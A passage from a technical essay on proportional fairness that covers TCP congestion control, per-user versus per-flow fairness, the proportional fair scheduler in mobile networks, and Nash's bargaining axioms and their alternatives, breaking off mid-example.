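
TCP Reno, which uses Jacobson's algorithm, is not proportionally fair. A Reno sender limits how many packets it can have in transit at once. This limit, its window, grows by about one packet per round trip and halves after a loss. When losses are rare, Kelly's model gives a rate of about

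x = (1/T)√(2/p),

where T is the round-trip time and p is the probability of losing a packet. If p quadruples, the rate halves, whereas under proportional fairness it would fall to a quarter. The square root corresponds to α = 2, with a weight of 2/T² for each flow.

In the two-link network, α = 2 with equal weights gives the long flow more than proportional fairness does. But if the long flow's round trip were twice as long as those of the short flows, Reno's weights would reduce its rate to 0.26, below the one third it gets under proportional fairness.

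Kelly shows that this bias could also affect where companies place equipment. Suppose a company can store copies of popular files at either of two sites. Users reach the nearer site over two short, congested links, and the farther one over one of those links and a long, uncongested link. If the long link's round-trip time is more than about 2.5 times that of a short one, users get faster downloads from the nearer site, although those downloads use twice as much congested capacity. Companies that chose the faster site would therefore overuse short links and underuse long ones.

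TCP Vegas, introduced in 1994, responds to queues before they cause losses. A Vegas sender compares its actual rate with the rate it would have if the queues were empty, and adjusts its window to keep typically one to three of its packets in queues along its path. If the target is two packets and the queueing delay is 20 milliseconds, the sender settles at 2/0.02 = 100 packets per second.

In *Understanding TCP Vegas* (2000), Low, Peterson and Wang recognised this as Kelly's formula, with the queueing delay as the price and the target number of packets as the weight. Vegas therefore settles at a weighted proportionally fair allocation, although its designers had not set out to maximise a sum of logarithms.

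Low and colleagues also found that the original description of Vegas was ambiguous. In the code, each sender has the same target number of packets, which gives ordinary proportional fairness. The published text implies a target that grows with the distance the data travel. If two senders share one congested link and one has twice the other's propagation delay, the code gives them equal rates, while the rule in the text gives the more distant sender twice the other's rate. Under Reno, a sender with twice the round-trip time gets half the rate.

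Vegas reaches its equilibrium only if the links have enough buffer space to hold the waiting packets. Otherwise the links drop packets and Vegas behaves like Reno.

Newer algorithms have made the overall allocation harder to describe. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards, observed in *New CC Algorithms* (2024) that developers had deployed two of them, CUBIC and BBR, without waiting for its specifications. Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, in *Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, call the situation a "Wild West" and note that concerns about fairness did not prevent deployment. Fairness remains a criterion in the RFC Editor's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, but Kelly's theory never became a binding rule for Internet traffic. Mobile networks used proportional fairness more directly, to share radio time.

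### When flows arrive and leave

Kelly's equilibrium assumes a fixed set of flows, but most transfers end once the file has arrived. A rule can also be judged by whether it keeps up with demand when transfers start at random and bring each link less data, on average, than it can carry. The rule is stable if, under these conditions, the number of unfinished transfers does not grow without limit.

Maximising total throughput can fail this test. In the two-link network, suppose short transfers put an average load of 0.5 on each link and long transfers add 0.4, for a total of 0.9. If short transfers always go first, long transfers can proceed only when neither link has a short transfer waiting. In the standard random model, that happens a quarter of the time. The long transfers need 0.4 of the time, so their backlog grows without limit even though both links have enough capacity.

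Every alpha-fair rule with α above zero avoids this failure in that model, whatever the weights. Massoulié therefore notes that stability does not distinguish between these rules. Knowing that a rule is stable also gives little information about how quickly transfers finish.

Massoulié then found properties particular to proportional fairness (α = 1). Earlier stability proofs for most of the family assumed exponentially distributed file sizes, under which the amount already sent does not help predict how much remains. He extended the proof for proportional fairness to a much broader class of size distributions, and to users who change routes during a transfer.

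He also compared proportional fairness with balanced fairness, a rule under which the long-run numbers of active transfers depend on average file sizes but not on how much the sizes vary. An operator could plan capacity without knowing whether traffic consists of many medium-sized files or a mixture of very small and very large ones. However, nobody knew a simple way for senders to implement balanced fairness in a general network.

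Massoulié modified proportional fairness to give it the same insensitivity to the distribution of file sizes. The modified rule sets the total rate on each route according to how much the largest possible sum of logarithms would change if one transfer left. When there are many transfers, its rates should be close to the proportionally fair ones. He proved that the probability of very large backlogs falls at the same exponential rate under the modified rule and balanced fairness, and conjectured that this also holds for proportional fairness.

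Partly for this reason, he called proportional fairness "an attractive candidate as a default". His other reasons were Kelly's decomposition and an argument from bargaining theory. These two support slightly different rules, because the decomposition relies on weights that users choose, while the bargaining argument leads to equal weights.

### Fairness between flows or between users

In most of this work, each term in the sum represents a flow, and one person can open many flows. If two people share a link and one opens nine flows while the other opens one, every alpha-fair rule with equal weights and α above zero gives the first person 90 percent of the capacity. In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), Bob Briscoe compared this to calling food rations fair because the boxes are all the same size, however many boxes each person gets.

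Ferragut and Paganini (2014) proved in *Network Resource Allocation for Users With Multiple Connections* that the problem extends from single links to networks. Under mild conditions on the network, a user who opens more connections on a route gets a higher total rate if everyone else's connections stay the same. In the two-link network, a long-flow user who opens a second connection raises their total rate from 1/3 to 1/2 under proportional fairness, and from 1/2 to 2/3 under max-min fairness. Every user has the same incentive, so the number of connections can grow without limit.

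Routers could not easily stop this by checking who owns each flow. Briscoe describes three pairs of computers that relay parts of each other's traffic, so that their three flows appear as nine. A fourth pair that sends a single flow over the same link then gets a tenth of the capacity, while each of the others gets three-tenths. A user can also gain by keeping flows running for longer. Briscoe imagines a refugee camp where the people in each bread queue share a loaf equally. One person joins every queue while the others are different each time, so that person gets far more bread than anyone else.

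Weighted proportional fairness has an answer to splitting. If a user's total weight is fixed, the user can divide a flow into several smaller ones, with the weight divided among them, without changing the total rate. This works only at α = 1. For a user with total rate X and weight w who opens k equal flows with weight w/k each, the terms add up to

w k^(α−1) X^(1−α)/(1−α).

A user who splits their traffic into k flows, dividing their weight equally among them, multiplies their effective weight by k^(α−1). At α = 2, four flows, each with a quarter of the original weight, together count as much as one flow with four times the original weight. At α = 1, the flows' utilities add up to w log X minus a constant, where w is the original weight and X is the user's total rate, so the user gains nothing by splitting.

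The weights solve the problem only if something limits them. Briscoe, who regards Kelly's work as the foundation of his argument, proposes to limit how much congestion each user causes. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a link that can carry 450. The excess is 50 out of 500, or 10 percent of the traffic. Over half a second, the users are responsible for 10 and 15 kilobits of congestion. Summing these amounts over time and across all of a person's flows removes the advantage of splitting traffic into more flows or running them for longer.

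Kelly's original scheme would have charged for congestion, but customers dislike unpredictable bills. Briscoe instead suggests that Internet providers keep flat fees and limit the congestion each customer may cause in a month. He defends the principle that "you get what you pay for" as a realistic basis for sharing between strangers.

Floyd and Allman (2008), in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, doubt that the Internet community accepts that principle. They warn that users with more money could starve those with less, and defend rough equality between flows as a simple goal that has worked with little support from the network. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on whether to count connections, pairs of computers, or something else. In practice, software developers imposed crude limits. One web standard advised browsers to keep at most two persistent connections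 to a server, and Windows XP Home allowed five simultaneous peer-to-peer connections.

Capacity can also be shared fairly among users, rather than among connections, without a market for congestion. Ferragut and Paganini apply the utility function to each user's total rate over all connections and routes. If users cooperate, their software can open and close connections until the rates reach the best allocation. If they do not, the network can refuse new connections at its edge, using a rule based on the users' utilities. Simulations of both methods produced the intended allocations.

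Alizadeh, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose another framework, Recursive Congestion Shares, which makes the allocation consistent with the Internet's commercial arrangements and independent of the congestion control algorithm each flow uses. Whether fairness is measured per path or per user also matters when one user sends data over several paths. *Design Rules for Low-Latency Multipath Congestion Control* (2026) finds that controlling each path separately risks giving that user an unfair advantage. In its example, coordinating the paths gives users approximately equal throughput.

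As with the groups of freelancers, the choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of α. Suppose two households share a link of 12 megabits per second. Ana lives alone and has one flow. Ben, who has two flows, lives with Carla, who has nine. Weighting flows equally gives Ana 1 megabit per second, Ben 2 and Carla 9. Weighting people equally gives each of them 4. Weighting households equally gives Ana 6 and leaves 6 for Ben and Carla to share. All three results hold for every α above zero, so someone has to choose the unit before proportional fairness can determine anyone's share.

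## The proportional fair scheduler in mobile networks

In a mobile network, the unit is usually the phone or other device, because the base station chooses which device to send data to at each moment. This choice is harder than dividing a link of fixed capacity because signal strength rises and falls, which engineers call fading. A radio signal reaches a phone along several paths, and the copies reinforce or cancel each other as the phone or the objects around it move. The base station has to decide when to serve each user as well as how often, while future rates are unknown. The proportional fair scheduler makes that decision one slot at a time.

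### The scheduling rule

Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, describe the rule as Qualcomm's High Data Rate system (HDR) used it to send data to phones. The system divided time into slots of 1.67 milliseconds. Each phone measures its signal and reports R_i, the rate at which it could currently receive data. The base station also keeps a running average T_i of the rate that user i has actually received. It gives the slot to the user with the largest ratio

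R_i / T_i

and then updates everyone's average:

new T_i = (1 − 1/t_c) × old T_i + (1/t_c) × (rate received in this slot).

The rate received in a slot is R_i for the user the scheduler serves and zero for everyone else. The constant t_c, measured in slots, sets the time scale of the average. With t_c = 1,000, or 1.67 seconds, each new slot has a weight of one thousandth in the average.

In an example from TU Berlin's *Scheduling Algorithms*, three users could currently receive 5, 2.5 and 3 units, and their averages are 4, 1 and 3.5. Dividing each user's current rate by their average gives 1.25, 2.5 and 0.86, so the scheduler serves the second user, even though that user has the lowest current rate. If the averaging window t_c is 100 slots, that user's average rises from 1 to 1.015 and the other two averages fall by 1 percent. The longer a user goes unserved, therefore, the more likely the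 scheduler is to serve them next.

### An example with two alternating slots

Suppose user A can receive 8 units in odd-numbered slots and 4 in even-numbered ones, while user B can receive 1 and 2, respectively. A is always faster, but B's rate is highest when A's is lowest. If both averages start at 1 and t_c is 10, the first four slots go as follows.

| Slot | Possible rates (A, B) | Averages before the slot (A, B) | Ratios (A, B) | User served |
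|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 8.00, 1.00 | A |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 1.70, 0.90 | 2.35, 2.22 | A |
| 3 | 8, 1 | 1.93, 0.81 | 4.15, 1.23 | A |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2.54, 0.73 | 1.58, 2.74 | B |

From then on, A gets every odd slot and B every even one. A receives 8 units half the time, averaging 4, and B receives 2 units half the time, averaging 1. At those averages, the ratios are 2 for A and 1 for B in odd slots, and the reverse in even slots, so the pattern continues.

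Other rules give quite different results.

| Rule | A's average | B's average | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve the faster user | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Proportional fair scheduler | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Share the slots equally at random | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Max-min fairness | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.78 |

To equalise the averages, max-min fairness has to give B all the even slots and two-thirds of the odd ones.

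Random sharing and the proportional fair scheduler both give each user half the slots, like the equal time shares in the machine example. But the scheduler gives each user the half that is better for them, so both receive a third more than under random sharing. Random sharing is therefore not Pareto efficient here.

### Why the rule climbs the sum of logarithms

Kushner and Whiting (2002), in *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions*, explain the rule as a series of small steps uphill. Suppose there are n users and the base station serves user i. That user's average changes by (R_i − T_i)/t_c, and every other user's average changes by −T_j/t_c. Since the slope of log T_j is 1/T_j, the sum of logarithms changes by about

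(1/t_c) × (R_i/T_i − n).

Only R_i/T_i depends on who gets the slot, so serving the user with the largest ratio produces the largest increase available.

The averages that the proportional fair scheduler settles at also pass Kelly's test. Call them T_1, …, T_n, and suppose t_c is large enough that they barely move. Let y_1, …, y_n be the averages under some other schedule. Under that schedule, the served user's ratio R/T, averaged over all slots, is y_1/T_1 + … + y_n/T_n. The proportional fair scheduler picks the largest ratio in every slot, so no schedule can have a higher average ratio. Its own average is T_1/T_1 + … + T_n/T_n = n, so the ratios y_i/T_i add up to at most n, as Kelly's test requires. In the two-slot example, n is 2 and the winning ratio is exactly 2 in every slot.

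For any α, the same reasoning gives a scheduler that serves the user with the largest R_i/T_i^α. In the two-slot example, every α from 0.5 to 1.5 gives the same averages, 4 and 1. B starts to get some of the odd slots only when α is above 1.5, and at α = 2 the averages are 3.13 and 1.11. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer α = 1 to nearby values.

An uphill step in each slot does not guarantee that the averages reach the maximum, since the rates keep changing at random. Kushner and Whiting published the missing proof in 2004. They show that when t_c is large, the averages closely follow a smooth path. Under their conditions, that path converges to the same point from any start, and no other admissible scheduler achieves a higher long-run sum of logarithms. The conditions on the rates are mild, requiring them to be bounded and to behave consistently over time. Their main result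 also assumes a fixed set of users who always have data waiting, though they extend the analysis to data that arrive at random.

With a finite t_c, the averages fluctuate near the resting point. In the example with t_c = 10, A's average ends up alternating between 3.79 and 4.21. A larger t_c reduces the fluctuation, but the scheduler then takes longer to adjust when a user's signal changes, such as when they walk behind a building.

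Kushner and Whiting also found that if a new user's average starts at zero, the user's ratio is enormous and the user takes slots even when the channel is very poor. They recommend starting from an estimate of the user's eventual average. They also add a small constant to every average in the ratio, because comparisons mean little when all the averages are close to zero.

### How much the timing is worth

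Viswanath and colleagues use the term "multiuser diversity" for the benefit of serving users when their channels are strong. If many users' channels vary independently, at least one is likely to be near its peak at any time. Earlier engineers had treated fading as a defect and tried to average it out, whereas this scheduler uses it.

Bonald, in *A Score-Based Opportunistic Scheduler for Fading Radio Channels*, gives a formula for the ideal case. Each user's rate, divided by its own mean, follows the same exponential distribution, and everybody always has data waiting. The n users then get equal numbers of slots, and each receives

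1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

times what they would get if the base station served everyone in turn, a method called round robin. The gain is 50 percent with two users and 108 percent with four. With ten, each user receives almost three times as much.

Gains are smaller under less ideal conditions. TETCOS's *5G scheduling* reports tests in the company's network simulator, with three base stations and ten users per station. The results below are for stationary users who always have data waiting. Jain's index measures equality and is 1 when all users have the same throughput and 1/n when one of n users has all of it.

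| | Round robin | Proportional fair | Maximum throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total without fading (megabits per second) | 214 | 214 | 397 |
| Total with fading (megabits per second) | 181 | 250 | 416 |
| Jain's index with fading | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

With fading, proportional fairness carried 38 percent more data than round robin and divided it slightly more equally among users. It also carried more than it did without fading. When the channels did not vary, it had no advantage over round robin, because there were no good moments to wait for. The two rules also carried nearly the same amount when users had only about 1.2 megabits per second of traffic each.

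*Some Properties of the Proportional Fair Scheduling Policy* (2004) finds a significant gain from the policy when there are many users and packets can wait longer than the channels take to change. A parked car with a steady signal gains little, and so does a video call whose packets cannot wait.

Viswanath and colleagues proposed creating fading artificially where too little occurs naturally. The base station sends the same signal from several antennas while varying their relative power and timing, so each user's reception rises and falls. They prove that with enough users, each user gets about an equal share of the time, at nearly the rate that user would get if the antennas were aimed at them. The phones need no new hardware and only have to report their signal quality, as before.

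### From Qualcomm's system to 5G

David Tse devised the rule for HDR and filed a patent on it with his co-inventors in May 1999. Jalali, Padovani and Pankaj published results for a cellular network in 2000, and in the same year HDR became the standard IS-856 (also known as 1xEV-DO). The engineers wanted a scheduler to exploit fading without starving distant users. In *Multiuser Diversity in Wireless Networks*, Tse (2001) already stated that the rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of long-term throughputs. Kushner and Whiting stress that the logarithm follows from the ratio the scheduler uses and that nobody chose it in advance. The logarithm in TCP Vegas had arisen in a similar way.

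Later systems kept the ratio but gave the scheduler more choices. HDR served one user per slot. According to TU Berlin, 4G schedulers decide every millisecond which user gets each resource block, a small slice of the available frequencies, so several users can share the same millisecond. In 5G, a slot can be as short as an eighth of a millisecond.

Chen and colleagues call proportional fairness an industrial benchmark, which could mean that operators use it or that engineers compare other schedulers with it. There is evidence of both, but neither proves the other. The 4G and 5G standards specify the reports and control messages that a scheduler uses but leave the scheduling rule to the manufacturer, so a phone's compliance with the standard is not evidence of which rule the base station follows.

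The evidence of deployment is strongest for the early systems. HDR used the rule, and Bonald, who worked at France Telecom, described it as "widely used in currently developed systems" for third-generation networks. For 4G, TU Berlin reports that most vendors use proportional fairness or a weighted version, with adjustments for different types of traffic. It overstates the rule's reach in saying that every 3G, 4G and 5G system uses it. The open-source base station software OCUDU, for example, lists round robin with service-quality weights and a "time-domain fair" scheduler among its options.

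Another open-source project, OpenAirInterface, does use proportional fairness, though the manual for its 5G base station software (2026) describes some departures from the simple rule. The scheduler serves retransmissions first, then automatically schedules any phone that has not had a chance to send data for a set period, by default ten frames, or 100 milliseconds. It then ranks the remaining users by the ratio of current to past rate. The top user gets resource blocks until none are left or the user has no more data, and the next user gets what remains. OpenAirInterface's *gNB MAC Scheduler Architecture* (2026) explains that developers can replace any stage separately, so an operator who installs the software need not keep the proportional fair stage.

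The inclusion of proportional fairness in simulation software is evidence that researchers use it as a comparison. MathWorks offers it in its 5G tools, along with a scheduler that favours the best channel and round robin, which is the default. NVIDIA's *Scheduling* documents a ready-made proportional fair scheduler for the company's Sionna research simulator. Researchers can easily test a new scheduler against proportional fairness with either product, but this does not show that a commercial network runs the same version.

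### Queues, deadlines and users with little to send

The proof that the scheduler maximises the sum of logarithms does not show whether it can keep up with demand. *Instability of the Proportional Fair Scheduling Algorithm for HDR* (2004) examines six versions of the scheduler, which differ in how they treat users with small queues. In one simple example, some user's queue grows without limit under each version, although another schedule would have kept every queue bounded.

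The two-slot example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1.8 units of data arrive for A in every slot and 1.2 for B. The base station could serve both by giving A half the odd slots, for an average of 2, and B all the other slots, for an average of 1.25. But A's long-run average cannot exceed 1.8, the rate at which its data arrive. A's ratio in odd slots is therefore at least 8/1.8, or about 4.4, and B would get an odd slot only if its own average fell below 0.225. If A competes whenever it has any data waiting, it takes every odd slot, including many it has too little data to fill. B gets at most the even slots, for an average of 1, and its queue grows by at least 0.2 units per slot.

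This is consistent with the earlier result that every alpha-fair rule with α above zero is stable when transfers arrive and leave. In that model, each unfinished transfer counts as a separate user, so a growing backlog receives more capacity. Here, B remains one user however much data is waiting.

One remedy is to serve the user with the largest product of queue length and current rate. B would then win an odd slot as soon as its queue was more than eight times as long as A's. However, users who request more data would also get more slots. That is reasonable while the network can carry all the traffic, but when it cannot, the heaviest users crowd out the others.

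Delay is a related weakness, because the ratio does not include how long a packet has waited. With HDR's memory of 1,000 slots, an unserved user's average takes about 1.2 seconds to halve. Someone whose signal suddenly weakens could lose a large part of a phone conversation before their ratio recovered. A shorter memory would help, but the scheduler would then have less time to wait for a user's signal to peak.

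Engineers have mostly dealt with this by treating urgent traffic separately. Viswanath and colleagues suggested dividing the frequencies into a steady channel for urgent data and a strongly fluctuating one for data that can wait. According to TU Berlin, 4G systems reserve regular slots for voice calls, and 5G schedulers add delay terms to the ratio. The resulting scheduler is still based on the proportional fair scheduler, but it no longer maximises the sum of log average rates.

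Bonald points out a less obvious problem with users who need little data, perhaps because the website they are visiting is slow. Their average throughput stays low, so their ratios stay high and they win almost any slot when they have data to send. Suppose two users have the same kind of fading, and one averages 10 percent of its mean channel rate while the other averages 90 percent. Whenever both have data, the light user wins nine times out of ten, almost regardless of whether its channel is good. The light user gets a quick response, but the network loses much of the gain from serving users when their channels are good.

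### Users at the edge of the cell

A user far from the base station has a weak signal, and the scheduler does not give that user extra time to make up for it. Tse called the rule "Resource fair, but not necessarily performance fair." If two users' channels fluctuate in the same way around different means, the users get equal time, and the weaker channel carries proportionally less data.

Even the equal division of time depends on how users' channels fade. Bonald considers one user with a constant rate and another whose rate fluctuates exponentially around its mean. The scheduler serves the steady user twice as often as the other. Users close to the base station often receive near the maximum rate, so their rates fluctuate less, and Bonald concludes that the scheduler favours them.

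That conclusion is reasonable if one counts slots, but less reasonable if one counts data. The fluctuating user gets only a third of the slots, but they are its best ones, so it receives about 71 percent of the data it would get with the base station to itself. The steady user receives 66 percent. Round robin would give each of them 50 percent.

Bonald's own scheduler restores equal time. It compares each user's current rate with that user's recent rates, perhaps the last 100, and serves whoever ranks highest. Each user is equally likely to rank highest, so all are served equally often, however their signals fade. With the steady and the fluctuating user, this would give the fluctuating user 75 percent of what it could get alone and the steady user 50 percent. The fluctuating user gains about 6 percent and the steady user loses 24 percent, so the change does not improve the allocation by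 Kelly's test. The stronger argument for Bonald's scheduler is that it avoids the problem with light users, because a user's rank does not depend on how much data they have received.

An operator who wants to do more for distant users can multiply their ratios by a weight or choose a larger α. Equal throughput has a drawback that is easy to miss when the set of users is fixed. Bonald also studies a cell, ignoring fading, in which downloads begin at random and end when the file has arrived. With equal time and a load of 80 percent, four downloads are in progress on average, whatever the distribution of file sizes. Under equal throughput, slow users occupy so much of the base station's time that, for exponentially distributed file sizes, more downloads are always in progress and the average download takes longer. Always serving the fastest user can be much worse, because when file sizes vary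 as widely as in real traffic, the expected number of unfinished downloads is infinite.

Massoulié and Roberts found max-min fairness preferable for random transfers across several links in a row. But Bonald's later comparison favours proportional fairness in a single cell without fading, where it gives each user equal time.

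## The bargaining and axiomatic arguments for α = 1

TCP Vegas and Qualcomm's scheduler both maximise a sum of logarithms, but their designers did not choose that sum as a standard of fairness. The arguments for α = 1 on grounds of fairness come mainly from economics. Chen and colleagues note that scholars have defended alpha fairness for over 70 years, and they leave the defence to others because their aim is to work out what the rule implies. The oldest argument for α = 1, by the mathematician John Nash, concerns bargaining.

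### Nash's premises

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two rational people who can both gain from a deal but have to agree on its terms. He asked how much each should expect to gain. Each person's utilities describe their choices between gambles, so an even chance of two outcomes has a utility halfway between the utilities of those outcomes. These utilities have no natural unit or zero. Nash assigned zero to the outcome in which the two fail to agree, which economists now call the disagreement point, so that utility measures the gain from a deal. The two can also agree to draw lots between feasible outcomes, so any mixture of those outcomes is feasible too.

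The solution has to meet four conditions:

- Pareto efficiency: no other feasible outcome is better for both people.
- Symmetry: if the feasible utilities look the same when the two people swap places, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the two would choose an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive constant does not change which outcome they choose.

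Nash does not list scale invariance among his assumptions, because it follows from utilities having no natural unit. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) lists it as a separate axiom.

The only rule that meets all four conditions maximises the product of the two gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have no money and swap belongings. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. This raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so leaving it with Bill would raise the sum of the gains from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56.

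### Why the premises force the product

If we rescale each person's utility so that both gain exactly 1 at the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains, no feasible outcome can have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could agree to a lottery with a small probability of that outcome and (1, 1) otherwise, and the product of their expected gains would exceed 1, the maximum.

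Nash then encloses the feasible set in a square with one side on the line where the gains add up to 2. The square is symmetric, so the two people must gain equally, and efficiency then requires (1, 1). The feasible set also contains (1, 1), so by independence they choose it there too. By scale invariance, converting back to the original units doesn't change the choice.

The bound of 2 is equivalent to Kelly's test. After the rescaling, each person's gain under an alternative is their original gain divided by their gain at the solution. Kelly's test requires these ratios to average no more than 1, which for two people means they sum to no more than 2.

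Anyone who already accepts the alpha-fair family and wants a reason to choose α = 1 has to rely on scale invariance. Every alpha-fair rule with α above zero, applied to gains, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and independence, because it maximises a fixed formula that treats everyone alike, but only α = 1 is also scale invariant. In the machine example, it was the only value at which the workers' speeds had no effect on their shares of the hour. Tian Lan writes in the encyclopedia article *Fairness* that independence contributes most to the uniqueness of Nash's result, which is true if the competitors include rules outside the alpha-fair family.

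Efficiency is the easiest condition to accept in a recommendation, although Kıbrıs mentions critics who doubt that real negotiations achieve it. Symmetry needs more care because, for Nash, it expresses equal bargaining skill, which is different from an equal moral claim. Without symmetry, the other conditions also allow weighted products, in which each person's gain has its own exponent. These exponents correspond to the weights in Kelly's network, where users who paid more received more. The case for equal weights therefore requires a reason to treat the parties as equals and a decision about whether the parties are flows, people or households.

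### Multiplying a utility and adding to it

When the two workers could not split the hour, proportional fairness selected the faster one, because utilities of (15, 1) have a larger product than (5, 2). Multiplying the slower worker's utilities by 100 gives products of 1,500 and 1,000, so the choice stays the same. Adding 10 to the faster worker's utility in both outcomes gives (25, 1) and (15, 2). The products are then 25 and 30, so the slower worker gets the machine.

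Multiplying someone's utility by c adds log c to the score of every allocation, so the ranking of allocations stays the same. Adding a constant to someone's utility can change the ranking, but it doesn't change Nash's own solution, because the disagreement point rises by the same amount and the gains over it stay the same.

Proportional fairness and Nash's solution therefore coincide when the disagreement point gives every user zero utility. Zero is a natural choice in a network, where a user without an agreement sends no data. Boche and Naik (2010), in *Revisiting Proportional Fairness*, set the disagreement point at zero and treat the two rules as equivalent.

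They can differ when people have something to fall back on. If rejected applicants keep their baseline utility, the natural disagreement point is everyone's baseline. The two workers above had baselines of 5 and 1, so their gains would be (10, 0) if the faster worker got the machine and (0, 1) if the slower one did. Both products are zero, so Nash's solution is a lottery. If the faster worker gets the machine with probability p, the expected gains are 10p and 1 − p, and their product is largest at p = 1/2. The same calculation for m places and n applicants who would all benefit gives each applicant a chance of m/n, however much they would benefit.

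Chen and colleagues study a different rule, which compares utilities including the baselines and would select the faster worker. Nash's argument supports their rule only if failing to agree would leave everyone with zero utility, which is worse than being rejected.

### Scale invariance and the size of a need

Suppose two patients share ten hours of a nurse's time. Each hour of care relieves the first patient's severe pain by 10 units and the second patient's mild pain by 1 unit. If no care counts as zero benefit, proportional fairness splits the nurse's time equally, as it did the machine's, and would still do so if the first patient gained 1,000 units an hour. The rule accounts for how quickly the benefit of extra care diminishes, but not for one patient's greater need.

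Hooker objected in 2013 that Nash's proof depends on a strong axiom that utilities are not comparable across people, which arguably rules out the comparisons needed to judge fairness. Chen and Hooker repeat this objection. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* notes that economists usually take invariance to units and origins to rule out comparing one person's utility with another's.

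*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion, that the lack of comparability is a reason to use the product. It argues that if utilities are not comparable, the product is the only social welfare function that satisfies the paper's conditions of efficiency and independence.

Both positions have merit, in different settings. A network operator can't compare utilities between people, so a rule that doesn't need such comparisons is useful to it. A hospital often has good evidence that one patient is in more pain than another, and scale invariance would make it ignore that evidence. Proportional fairness still trades one person's gain against another's, counting equal percentage gains equally.

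Boche and Naik give an argument for α = 1 that applies only to wireless networks. They measure a user's signal quality as transmission power divided by interference. If the interference at each user is known and fixed, swapping power levels between users leaves the product of signal qualities unchanged. With powers of 4 and 1 and interference of 1 and 2, the product is 2 before and after the swap, whereas the sum falls from 4.5 to 3. Boche and Naik prove that a central controller is indifferent to such swaps only under proportional fairness. This indifference treats users equally in assigning power levels, but a user with heavy interference still gets a worse signal from the same power. The argument also treats interference as fixed, although it changes when other users' power changes.

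### Independence and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has attracted criticism for decades. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with another axiom and found a different solution. As Kıbrıs explains, they kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but required that a person not end up with less when more outcomes become feasible and the other party's largest possible gain stays the same.

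Suppose two people can choose gains of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or a lottery over these. Nash's solution is (75, 75). Now suppose (100, 70) also becomes possible. For any gain the first person might have, the second can now gain at least as much as before. But Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), because the product of their gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000. The second person's gain therefore falls from 75 to 70.

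The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could have. Each could gain at most 100 both before and after the change, so the solution gives them equal gains. These rise from 75 each to about 76.9 each, the expected gain from a lottery that yields (100, 70) about 77 percent of the time and (0, 100) otherwise.

The example is a fair criticism of Nash's rule as a way of sharing new opportunities, but it does not show that (100, 70) is unfair. The first person's gain rises by a third and the second person's falls by a fifteenth, and proportional fairness is designed to allow exchanges like that. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, someone can still lose from new opportunities if the other party's largest possible gain rises. Kıbrıs shows that a rule giving everyone equal gains avoids such losses, but that rule isn't scale invariant.

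Removing options can also make the two solutions differ. If two people split $100 and utility is money, both rules give each person $50. Now suppose that one of them cannot use more than $50. Nash's solution is still $50 each, because the outcomes that were removed were not the ones chosen. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives $33.33 to the person with the limit and $66.67 to the other, in proportion to the most each could use ($50 and $100). One objection to Nash's solution is that it gives one person everything they can use and the other only half. An objection to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is that someone gets less merely because they could not have used more. Neither objection seems compelling enough to settle which axiom fairness requires.

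*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) shows that solutions also exist between the two. Under a weaker form of independence, the rule still uses a weighted product of normalised utilities, but the weights depend on the bargaining problem. All of these alternatives concern independence, so they offer little to someone who accepts Hooker's objection. Chen and Hooker note that the axiomatic case for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also relies on utilities not being comparable.

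### How bargainers might reach Nash's solution

Axioms describe the result of a negotiation but not how the parties reach it. In 1953 Nash proposed a game to explain this, in which both parties state a demand at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, the parties will probably get only their disagreement payoffs, but there is some chance that they get what they demanded. As that chance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution.

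Ariel Rubinstein's game of 1982 is closer to ordinary haggling. Two people take turns proposing how to divide one unit of a good, until one accepts the other's proposal. Waiting a round multiplies the value of any share by a factor δ below 1. Suppose both have the same δ and whoever proposes keeps x. The responder could wait and propose next, which is worth δx now, so the proposer must offer at least that much. The shares x and δx add up to 1, and hence

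x = 1/(1 + δ).

The proposer gets 52.6 percent if δ is 0.9 and 50.25 percent if it is 0.99. More generally, the outcome of this game converges to Nash's solution as the players become more patient. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved this in 1986, and Kıbrıs reports it.

In *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, John Harsanyi (1956) connected Nash's solution to an older theory by Frederik Zeuthen, in which the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession. Suppose a rich person and a poor person are dividing $100. The rich person's utility from receiving x dollars is x, and the poor person's is √x. The poor person proposes $50 each, while the rich person proposes $80 for themselves and $20 for the poor person.

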